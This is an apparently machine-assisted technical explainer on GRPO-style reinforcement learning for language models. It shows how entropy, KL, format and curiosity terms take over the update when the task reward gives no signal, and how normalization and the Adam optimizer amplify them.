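# Auxiliary training terms when the task reward gives no signal

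## How several training signals are combined, and when the task reward gives none

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is a standard stage in training large language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and operate software tools. The task reward is the score for achieving the goal of the training, such as giving a correct answer or writing a program that passes its tests. Most training set-ups add auxiliary terms to this reward, for example to encourage exploration, hold the model close to an earlier version of itself, or enforce a layout or length. Developers intend these terms to help in a minor way, so they multiply each one by a coefficient chosen to keep its effect small before adding it to the total.

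That balance depends on the task reward differing between attempts. If a model tries a hard problem eight times and fails every time, all eight attempts get the same task reward, so any preference among them in the update comes from the auxiliary terms.

### From a score to an update

A model under this kind of training is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the actions are tokens, the word fragments it writes one after another. Training samples an attempt at a prompt, known as a rollout, scores it, and nudges the model's parameters so that the rollout becomes more probable if it beat some baseline and less probable if it fell short. In symbols, the policy gradient is

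$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rollout, $\theta$ the parameters and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability the model gives to that rollout. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more likely. The factor $A$ is the advantage, the reward minus the baseline. Its sign decides whether the rollout gets reinforced or suppressed, and its size decides how strongly. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the particular rollout leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and makes it less noisy.

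The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with the critic. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

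$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average reward and $s_r$ the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same $A_i$. The DeepSeek team drew 64 rollouts per question, but groups of 8 or 16 are now more usual. Dividing by the group's spread is called standard-deviation normalization, and some later variants only subtract the mean (mean-only normalization). In both versions the advantage measures only how a rollout did relative to the others in its group, so a rollout in a uniformly good group gets the same advantage as one in a uniformly bad group.

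### The auxiliary terms

The entropy of a policy, $H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is zero when the policy puts all its probability on one action. An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping entropy high, so that it does not settle on one way of answering before it has tried others.

A KL penalty penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own rollouts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says it guards against language drift, over-optimization of an imperfect reward, and the loss of skills learned earlier.

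An agent receives a curiosity reward for reaching situations that are new to it. A common measure of novelty is the error in the agent's own prediction of what happens next. The reward is meant for tasks where success is so rare that undirected trial and error would hardly ever achieve it.

Length terms raise or lower the score based on the answer's length, mostly to curb rambling. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, penalizes answers that hit the length limit, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's reasoning model. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler term, multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks as the logarithm of the number of reasoning steps grows.

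A format reward rewards a model for layout, such as placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined a format reward with its accuracy reward, weighting the two equally. Models learn formats quickly. In one replication, according to the survey, the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. The survey also found no rigorous ablation showing that format rewards help.

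These terms are all optional. For example, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration and avoids format rewards because they can hinder exploration.

### Two channels into the update

A developer can add a term in two places. In the reward channel, the term joins the task reward before anything else happens, so that rollout $i$ has a total reward $R_i=r_i+c\,f_i$, with $f_i$ the auxiliary score and $c$ its coefficient. GRPO then computes the advantage from $R_i$. In the loss channel, the term skips the advantage and contributes a gradient of its own. With one term in the reward and two in the loss, the update for a prompt looks like this (leaving out the clipping that GRPO inherits from PPO):

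$$\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i(R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}_{\text{reward channel}}\;+\;\underbrace{\alpha\,\nabla_\theta H-\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}}_{\text{loss channel}}$$

Developers usually add format, length and curiosity scores to the reward, because these scores are computed from a finished attempt and can't be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters. Entropy and KL divergence are functions of the model's own probabilities, so developers can differentiate them directly and usually put them in the loss. *TreeRPO* (2025), for example, includes both in the loss, with coefficients of magnitude 0.001.

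The KL penalty has been applied in both the reward and the loss. PPO-based training from human feedback subtracts it from the reward at every token. *DeepSeekMath* moved it to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04, to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. Shah and colleagues showed that this choice changes what the model learns. They calculated that the simplest estimate of the divergence, the log-ratio itself, gives the correct gradient on average when it is in the reward. In the loss, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty only adds noise, and some of their runs with it became unstable. With the estimate that GRPO uses, training was stable when the penalty was in the loss, even though its gradient is biased there, but prone to collapse when the penalty was in the reward.

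### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and an automatic checker scores each attempt 1 or 0. If two attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt gets about −0.58. The update pushes the model towards the two successes and, more weakly, away from each of the six failures.

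| Correct out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows every score equals the mean, so the formula divides zero by zero. Liu and colleagues note that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case. Many add a tiny constant to the denominator, which gives the same result. A prompt whose rollouts all received the same task reward is called a zero-variance prompt. Under right-or-wrong scoring, its rollouts form either an all-fail group or an all-pass group. GRPO treats the two groups identically, even though the model cannot yet do the task in the first case and has little left to learn from it in the second.

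Dropping the division does not bring the signal back. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$ the GRPO update on a prompt is exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradient directions of the correct and the wrong rollouts. Under mean-only normalization the multiplier is $\sigma^2$ instead. Both are zero when $k$ is 0 or $G$. (The proof covers right-or-wrong rewards and the first step after sampling, and sets the KL penalty aside.)

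The auxiliary terms still act on the model when the task reward gives no signal. If all eight rollouts have the same task reward, that reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, leaving $c\,(f_i-\operatorname{mean}(f))$ in the numerator. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but three have the required layout. Those three get a positive advantage and the other five a negative one, so the model learns layout from a prompt meant to teach algebra. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, and when that spread is small, the effect can be much larger than $c$ would suggest. The entropy and KL terms in the loss do not depend on differences between rollouts. Their gradients keep acting on the prompt as before, with no task gradient to oppose them.

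### How common these prompts are

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts is unanimous (all succeed or all fail) with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, this is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. So the share of unanimous groups depends mostly on how many prompts are very easy or very hard for the model.

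Real collections contain plenty of both. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that come with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. They estimated that 59% of prompts would give no task signal with groups of four, 44% with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. The model never solved about 4% of the problems and always solved 7%, and for those the estimated chance of no signal stays at 100% whatever the group size. These figures describe one fixed model, and training changes the success rates.

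Measurements from training runs are in the same range or higher. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained six Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with groups of eight. The share of groups with no variance in reward ranged from 28% in the 14-billion-parameter model to 45% in the smallest, which has half a billion parameters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, 24.8% of groups were all-fail and 15.2% all-pass. They had selected problems that this same model solves 30 to 50% of the time, for which the formula predicts that at most 6% of groups have no variance. Presumably the success rates spread out quickly once training began, or the initial estimates were rough.

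The absolute figures also depend heavily on the set-up. In separate sensitivity tests by He and colleagues, the collapse rate at the same sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) was only 8%. They attribute the difference to other non-standard settings. Raising the group size from two to eight cut the rate from 52% to 20%, and collapse was more common on the easiest and hardest problems than on those in between.

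Across 245 configurations, a higher share of zero-variance groups in the first 100 steps was associated with lower final accuracy (a correlation of −0.785). *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail prompts and relative performance. These correlations don't establish that the missing signal caused the poor results, since a weak model on hard problems would have both.

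Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, analyzed the logs of a 16,882-step GRPO run on the MATH dataset, again with groups of eight. Zero-variance groups appeared in 58.8% of steps overall, and the share rose from 53.6% in the early stage to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% in the late stage.

Much of the growth seems to come from the model succeeding more often. All-fail groups tend to dominate early, when the task is hard for the model, and all-pass groups accumulate as it improves. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), on agents that operate phone apps, found that low-variance groups were most concentrated where the mean reward was close to its maximum. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme figure in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. When they trained models to call software tools, only about a fifth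 of prompts carried any signal, even though they had filtered the training data beforehand. If a model solved a prompt on every rollout in one pass through the data, the probability that it did so again in the next pass was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn ones.

Small prompt sets are probably affected most. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts, each repeated about 80 times, but began to learn once the set grew to 1,000. The paper attributes the failure to saturated groups, but it did not report the share of groups with zero variance, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

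### What is left acting

He and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero and used correctness as the only reward. In a run like theirs, a zero-variance group uses computing time without changing the model, whereas auxiliary terms would let the same group still change it. Yu and colleagues describe a growing fraction of their training steps as guided only by the KL penalty. The safety paper gives an example: if all the responses to a prompt are unsafe and therefore score the same, only the KL term acts on them, and it pulls the model towards the reference whether or not the reference was any safer.

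Researchers disagree about what the auxiliary terms should do on these prompts. Encouraging exploration may be the only way to get a first success on an all-fail prompt, but on an all-pass prompt it offers little benefit and risks losing answers that already work. Some researchers would let the auxiliary terms guide training until the task reward appears. Others would switch them off or leave the prompt out of the update, and still others think the problem lies in how advantages are calculated from rewards.

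## How a small auxiliary term comes to decide the whole update

How an auxiliary term takes over on a zero-variance prompt depends on whether the developer added it to the loss or to the reward. In the loss, its gradient keeps its usual size while the task gradient disappears. In the reward, GRPO's normalization can scale it up to the size of a full task reward, almost regardless of its coefficient.

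### In the loss, the task gradient disappears and the rest stays

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of language-model agents, proved a limit on the size of the task gradient. With $A$ for the advantage (here without division by the spread) and $s$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the task gradient for a prompt is the average of $A\,s$ over rollouts. Along any direction $u$ of length one, its component is the average of $A\,\langle u,s\rangle$, where $\langle u,s\rangle$ is the component of $s$ along $u$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors:

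$$\big|\mathbb{E}[A\,\langle u,s\rangle]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\langle u,s\rangle^2]}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2}$$

The last step holds because a component of a vector is never longer than the vector. Since $A$ is the reward minus its mean, $\mathbb{E}[A^2]$ is the variance of the reward on that prompt. The inequality holds for every direction, including the one in which the gradient points, so

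$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2}$$

If the reward variance falls to a hundredth of its former value, the upper bound on the task gradient falls to a tenth. At zero variance, the gradient is zero. A prompt with high variance can still have a weak gradient, because the bound only limits how large the gradient can be.

The entropy and KL gradients do not contain the advantage, so this argument gives no reason for them to shrink. As the variance falls, their share of the total update approaches one. The gradients Wang and colleagues measured in their own runs are consistent with this.

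Standard-deviation normalization makes the change more abrupt. *TRiMS* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, notes that under right-or-wrong scoring, the squared advantages in a mixed group always add up to the group size, whatever the ratio of right to wrong answers. With GRPO's normalization, the limit above therefore no longer falls gradually with the variance. It stays constant as long as at least one rollout's score differs from the others, and drops to zero when all the scores are the same. The number of groups whose rollouts all score the same is thus a reasonable first measure of how much task signal a batch has lost.

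### How much weight the auxiliary terms gain

Suppose a share $q$ of the prompts in a batch has zero variance. The batch gradient is the average over all prompts, which gives

$$g=(1-q)\,\bar g_{\text{task}}+\bar g_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{task}}$ is the average task gradient over the prompts that have one, and $\bar g_{\text{aux}}$ is the average auxiliary gradient over all prompts, including its coefficient. The ratio of the auxiliary part to the task part is $1/(1-q)$ times what it would be if every prompt had a task signal.

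| Share of zero-variance prompts | Relative weight of the auxiliary terms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 |

If the share of steps that Yu and colleagues logged is also a share of prompts, the relative weight of the KL penalty in their MATH run rose from about 2.2 to 2.6 times its nominal value, with the coefficient unchanged. In the tool-calling experiments by Liu, Qian and colleagues, only a fifth of prompts had any signal, so the penalty's relative weight would be about five times its nominal value.

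This rough estimate assumes that the auxiliary gradient is about equally strong on both kinds of prompt, and that the remaining informative prompts are as informative as before. The second assumption probably fails late in training, when many mixed groups contain only one failure.

A factor of 2.5 is also modest by itself. It makes a coefficient of 0.001 act like 0.0025, and a developer who knows $q$ can compensate by multiplying the coefficient by $1-q$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, recommends logging $q$ from the first step. But this rescaling corrects only the batch average. Zero-variance prompts still provide no task gradient, so the model's behaviour on them changes only through the auxiliary terms and whatever carries over from other prompts.

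When the task reward gives no gradient, the direction of the update depends on the auxiliary term. The KL penalty is at its minimum when the model equals the reference, so its gradient is zero there and generally grows as the model moves away. It can only pull the model back toward the reference. The gradient of an entropy bonus does not vanish near the starting model, so the bonus flattens the model's choices from the first step onward. On a zero-variance prompt, there is no task gradient to preserve the choices worth keeping.

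### A test on problems with no task signal

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect of the KL penalty on such prompts, using 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved in either all of 512 attempts or none. The researchers ran GRPO on this set and on ordinary MATH problems, with groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001, and tracked divergence from the reference model, average advantage and accuracy. The advantage signal vanished on the 190 problems. They concluded that the KL term dominated the update and that such problems mainly keep the model from changing.

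The selection was strict enough for the purpose. A problem with no success in 512 attempts probably has a success rate below 0.6%, so fewer than one in twenty groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer. The measurements are less direct, because the paper does not give the size of the KL gradient and the average advantage is a weak indicator. Subtracting the mean makes the advantages in any group average to zero, though an average weighted by answer length can differ from zero. The measurements agree with the algebra, which is the main support for the conclusion.

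If training starts at the reference model, the update that the KL term dominates is also very small. The term's gradient starts at zero, and without a task gradient nothing moves the model away from the reference. Other runs in the same paper fit this reading. The researchers trained the model on one problem at a time, and on three of the hard problems the reward both started and ended at zero. After those runs, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, was 62.8%, 63.6% and 64.0%, compared with 64.0% for the untrained model. On another hard problem, the reward rose from 0.02 to 1.00, and MATH-500 accuracy fell to 48.0%.

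The experiment supports the claim that the task signal vanishes and the KL term remains. It does not cover the usual situation, in which informative prompts have already moved the model and the KL term pulls it back on uninformative ones. It also does not test an entropy bonus, which would have acted from the start.

### In the reward, the coefficient cancels

Adding the term to the reward has a different effect. When every rollout in a group has the same task reward, subtracting the group mean leaves only $c\,(f_i-\bar f)$, where $f_i$ is the auxiliary score of rollout $i$ and $c$ the coefficient. The standard deviation of the total reward is $c\,s_f$, where $s_f$ is the standard deviation of the auxiliary scores, because adding a constant does not change a spread and multiplying by $c$ multiplies it by $c$. The advantage is therefore

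$$A_i=\frac{c\,(f_i-\bar f)}{c\,s_f}=\frac{f_i-\bar f}{s_f}$$

and $c$ has dropped out. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, stated this result for all-fail groups, in an account of agents that collapsed when rewarded for predicting their next observation. The algebra is the same for all-pass groups.

Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a problem. Seven have the required layout and earn a format reward of 0.1, and one does not. The mean reward is 0.0875, so the seven lie 0.0125 above it and the eighth lies 0.0875 below. Dividing these deviations by the rewards' sample standard deviation, 0.0354, gives each well-formatted answer an advantage of about +0.35 and the badly formatted one about −2.47. If the format reward is 0.01 instead, the deviations and the standard deviation are all ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same.

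In a group with four right and four wrong answers, all formatted equally well, a wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.94. The update therefore penalizes a missing marker on an unsolved problem 2.6 times as strongly as a wrong answer on a problem the model solves half the time.

−2.47 is the most extreme advantage possible in a group of eight. Wang gives the limit for $n$ values as $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, which a group reaches when one value differs and all the others are equal. The limit rises with the number of values normalized together. In some agent training, every step of every rollout counts as a separate value, so a group can contain 200 values, for which the limit is about 14.

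*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) examines the same problem in a reward designed to be safe. Gwak and Ritter trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without reference answers, scoring each response +1 if it agreed with the majority and −1 if not. To the score of each agreeing response they added a small preference term, between −0.05 and +0.05, based on how the model's uncertainty varied over the response. Agreeing responses therefore scored at least 0.95, so the preference could never outweigh the vote. In a unanimous group, though, every response received the same +1, so the preference alone determined the advantages, which were still of ordinary size. They also point out that a unanimous group may be wrong.

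In their case, average accuracy over four benchmarks after two passes through the data was 2.08 percentage points higher with the preference scores added than with the vote alone. This gain does not show that the content of the preference helped, since any variation among the responses would have activated the same groups. They suggest shuffling the preference scores among the agreeing responses as a closer control. This would keep the sizes of the advantages in each group exactly the same but remove their connection to the responses' quality.

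Normalization scales accidental differences between rewards along with intended ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus an error, and shows that when the true values are close together, dividing by the spread magnifies the errors to order one. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers with a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, error-free rewards.

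The cancellation also complicates monitoring. Liu and colleagues count a prompt as useful if its rewards vary within the group, whichever reward the developer feeds into GRPO. If developers compute the share of useful prompts on the total reward, adding a format reward raises that share, and the eight wrong answers above count as a useful group. To see the problem, developers have to log the variance of the task reward alone.

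### When the coefficient still matters

The cancellation is exact only without the tiny constant $\epsilon$ that many implementations add to the denominator. Gwak and Ritter include this floor in their formula:

$$A_i=\frac{f_i-\bar f}{s_f+\epsilon/c}$$

With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the floor is irrelevant at any ordinary coefficient. In the format example, the floor would halve the advantages only if $c$ fell to about three millionths. Reducing the coefficient weakens the term only at that scale. If every rollout has the same auxiliary score, the advantages are zero whatever the coefficient.

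A second small term in the same reward also affects the update. Wang's agents received a prediction reward and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. If one of these varies much more than the other in an all-fail group, the advantages follow it at full size. The coefficients matter only when the two vary by similar amounts, where they set how much each contributes. Lowering both coefficients tenfold changes nothing, because only their ratio enters the advantage. Lowering just one gives the other more influence but leaves the overall size of the advantages unchanged.

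In mixed groups, the task reward supplies most of the spread in rewards, and the coefficient works roughly as intended. An example is a group of four right and four wrong answers in which one wrong answer is badly formatted. The table compares how much advantage that answer loses relative to an otherwise identical, well-formatted one.

| Group of eight | Loss at a format reward of 0.1 | Loss at 0.01 |
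|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| All wrong | 2.83 | 2.83 |

With a format coefficient of 0.1, bad formatting is penalized about 16 times as heavily in the all-wrong group as in the mixed one. With a coefficient of 0.01, the ratio is about 150. A developer who lowers the coefficient because the model overemphasizes layout therefore weakens the format signal in mixed groups, where the task reward already kept it in proportion, but leaves it at full strength in all-wrong groups, where it is the only signal.

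Mean-only normalization, which skips the division by the standard deviation, makes the auxiliary term's effect scale with its coefficient again. The badly formatted answer among eight wrong ones then gets an advantage of −0.0875 at a format reward of 0.1 and −0.00875 at 0.01, compared with −0.5 for a wrong answer in an evenly split group. But removing the division may make the format harder to learn. *GDPO* (2026) compared both versions on small Qwen2.5 models learning to call tools. With the division, 76% of outputs had the correct format. Without it, none did, although the correctness reward in training was higher. The paper interprets this as instability, so the low weight of the format reward may not be the whole explanation. The division is also useful on ordinary prompts, where it acts as an adaptive step size, according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026).

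A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. TRiMS adopted this because groups with a single correct answer were getting excessive advantages. If the rewards in the batch have a standard deviation of 0.5, the badly formatted answer in the example gets an advantage of −0.175. This limits the auxiliary term's effect as long as the batch contains both solved and unsolved problems, because the differences in reward between prompts keep the denominator large.

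Dividing by the batch-wide spread of the advantages, as many PPO implementations do, offers less protection. When the model has nearly mastered its training problems, all the advantages are small, and so is their spread. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that the division then stretched the advantages into a large and growing range. Without the division, the advantages stayed small, training reward was similar, and results on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition were better. That experiment used a critic rather than groups, so GRPO is not the only method that can enlarge small differences.

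### What the optimizer does with a small gradient

The gradient is not yet the update. Most language-model training uses the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. As Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, set out the rule, the optimizer keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

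$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small floor. The formula omits weight decay and a correction for the first steps. If all recent gradients were a hundred times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ would both be a hundred times smaller, and the step would be the same size.

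The effect on auxiliary terms in the loss can be derived. Suppose 60% of prompts permanently lose their task signal. Under plain gradient descent, the task's contribution to each step falls to 40% of its old value and the auxiliary contribution stays the same. Adam divides both contributions by $\sqrt v$, which also falls because task gradients made up most of it. If the task gradients pointed consistently in one direction, $\sqrt v$ falls to 40% and the auxiliary contribution becomes 2.5 times as large. If they were mostly independent sampling noise, $\sqrt v$ falls only to about 63% and the auxiliary contribution becomes 1.6 times as large. Adam therefore changes how far the auxiliary term moves the model, but on a given parameter the ratio of auxiliary to task contribution rises to 2.5 times its old value under either optimizer.

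If the task gradient disappears from every prompt for long enough, $\sqrt v$ shrinks to the size of the auxiliary gradient. The auxiliary coefficient then appears in both the numerator and denominator of the update and cancels, much as it does in GRPO's normalization. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.0001 would then move the parameters about as fast as one with 0.001.

This takes time because $v$ is a running average of past squared gradients. With the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$, $\sqrt v$ takes about 4,600 steps without task gradients to fall to a tenth of its value, which is longer than many training runs. With $\beta_2=0.95$, it takes about 90. A single uninformative batch among normal ones therefore causes almost no enlargement.

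The floor $\varepsilon$ sets another limit, because once $\sqrt v$ is well below it, the step shrinks in proportion to the gradient. Older work on other kinds of training shows this. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found that updates shrank when gradients approached the default floor of $10^{-8}$, and that lowering the floor to $10^{-15}$ improved a model with 4.8 billion parameters. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also reports that Adam needed a smaller floor to keep its steps independent of the scale of the loss.

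Gradients in reinforcement learning can be far smaller than the default $\varepsilon$. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, most were below $10^{-14}$. The developers found that the usual settings could prevent training from converging, and chose $\varepsilon=10^{-15}$ and $\beta_2=0.95$. For a steady gradient of $10^{-14}$, the default $\varepsilon$ gives a step of about a millionth of the learning rate, while the smaller one gives about nine tenths of it. These settings enlarge the steps from weak auxiliary gradients as well as weak task gradients, and the lower $\beta_2$ makes this happen faster. MiniMax-M1 was trained without a KL penalty, so the risk did not arise from that term.

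Momentum may add to the effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no alignment between the current gradient and the running average $m$ in reinforcement learning (a cosine similarity of −0.007, against 0.997 in supervised training). Gradients that change direction at every step largely cancel in $m$. A small auxiliary gradient that keeps the same direction would accumulate there, although Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure one separately.

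The closest experimental support comes from a toy problem. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies an objective that deliberately weakens the gradient to keep a policy exploring. The researchers optimized a one-dimensional policy with Adam at floors of $10^{-8}$, 0.1 and 1. At the default floor of $10^{-8}$, Adam's rescaling largely undid the weakening.

In language models the evidence is indirect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that AdamW changed roughly 9% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, while plain gradient descent changed about 0.01%. They conjecture that AdamW enlarges tiny updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. Neither experiment isolates an auxiliary gradient on zero-variance prompts, so the claim that Adam enlarges this gradient is still derived rather than measured. Since plain gradient descent matched AdamW's accuracy in most of their comparisons,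 it looks feasible to test the claim directly by running the same prompts and entropy bonus under both optimizers and comparing how far the model drifts.

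## The case for letting curiosity lead while the task reward is absent

A curiosity reward is meant to dominate training while the task reward is absent, whereas most auxiliary terms dominate only by accident. An agent that has never received the task reward gets no gradient from it, so something else has to move the agent to places where it can succeed. Supporters argue that novelty is a reasonable guide until then, and that the curiosity reward fades as the environment becomes familiar. Their case depends on whether seeking novelty leads to the task reward, and on whether the curiosity reward then fades enough for the task reward to guide training.

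### Paying an agent for surprise

The standard method adds the two rewards at every step:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\beta\,r_{\text{curiosity}}$$

Before the first success, $r_{\text{task}}$ is zero, so the agent maximizes only the curiosity reward, whatever positive value its coefficient $\beta$ has.

One way to define curiosity is as prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used one network $\phi$ to condense each observation into a list of features, and a second network to predict the features of the next observation $x_{t+1}$ from the current observation $x_t$ and the action $a_t$. The reward is the surprise at what actually happens:

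$$r_{\text{curiosity}}=-\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1})\mid x_t,a_t\big)$$

In practice they used the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. The predictor trains alongside the agent, so a transition pays less the more often the agent has seen it. (Wang's agents, which collapsed, had the opposite incentive, a reward for accurate predictions.)

How well curiosity works depends on the features the agent predicts. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. Features from a random, untrained network worked surprisingly well. Burda and colleagues also learned features by training a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. This training favours features that represent the parts of the scene the agent controls.

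Curiosity can also be defined as novelty. The simplest version counts visits and gives larger rewards for rarely visited states, but in a video game almost no image repeats exactly. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this problem by training one network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The agent's reward is the first network's error, which is large on observations unlike those seen before. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, note that these rewards are self-regulating, since errors shrink as the agent revisits the same states.

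### A maze and some games

The clearest evidence for curiosity comes from a maze experiment by Burda and colleagues. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. It could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing, and received a task reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, so they never had a useful gradient. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time.

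They also trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents using the action-inference features scored more points than a randomly acting agent in about 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for those using random features. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. The researchers suggest that game designers arrange levels so that a player seeking novelty also makes progress. If so, the link between novelty and score comes partly from how games are designed and may not hold for other tasks. It did not hold for every game either. In Pong, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximizing the number of bounces.

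For five Atari games with sparse rewards, the team added a curiosity reward with a coefficient of 0.01 to the game score, which had a coefficient of 1.0. They did not tune either coefficient. The table gives mean scores and standard errors for four of the games, over three runs of 100 million frames.

| Game | Task reward only | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 999 ± 221 | 1,165 ± 54 |
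| Venture | 0 ± 0 | 416 ± 416 |
| Private Eye | 5,020 ± 395 | 3,037 ± 952 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,783 ± 692 | 2,505 ± 5 |

Burda and colleagues report improvements in four of the five games but say the differences are not large. In Venture, the standard error equals the mean, as happens when only one of three runs scores, so curiosity made a first success possible there but not reliable.

The curiosity reward probably had a stronger effect in training than its coefficient of 0.01 suggests. The team's PPO set-up rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If the mixed runs kept that setting, the 0.01 cancelled out until the first task reward arrived, just as the coefficient of a format reward cancels out in a group where every attempt fails. This is useful for a curiosity reward because the coefficient can be small enough to do little harm later without weakening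 the search at the start.

### When the surprise never runs out

The curiosity reward fades only if the environment is learnable. When a transition is random, a perfect predictor's average surprise equals the transition's entropy, so the reward never falls to zero and is highest where the environment is most random. The standard illustration is a television that shows unpredictable pictures. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the failure as confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data would reduce.

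Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by adding a television to the nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers had not seen this effect in their game experiments, but they warn that it does not require true randomness. A predictor that is too weak, or that sees too little of the scene, also leaves prediction error that never goes away.

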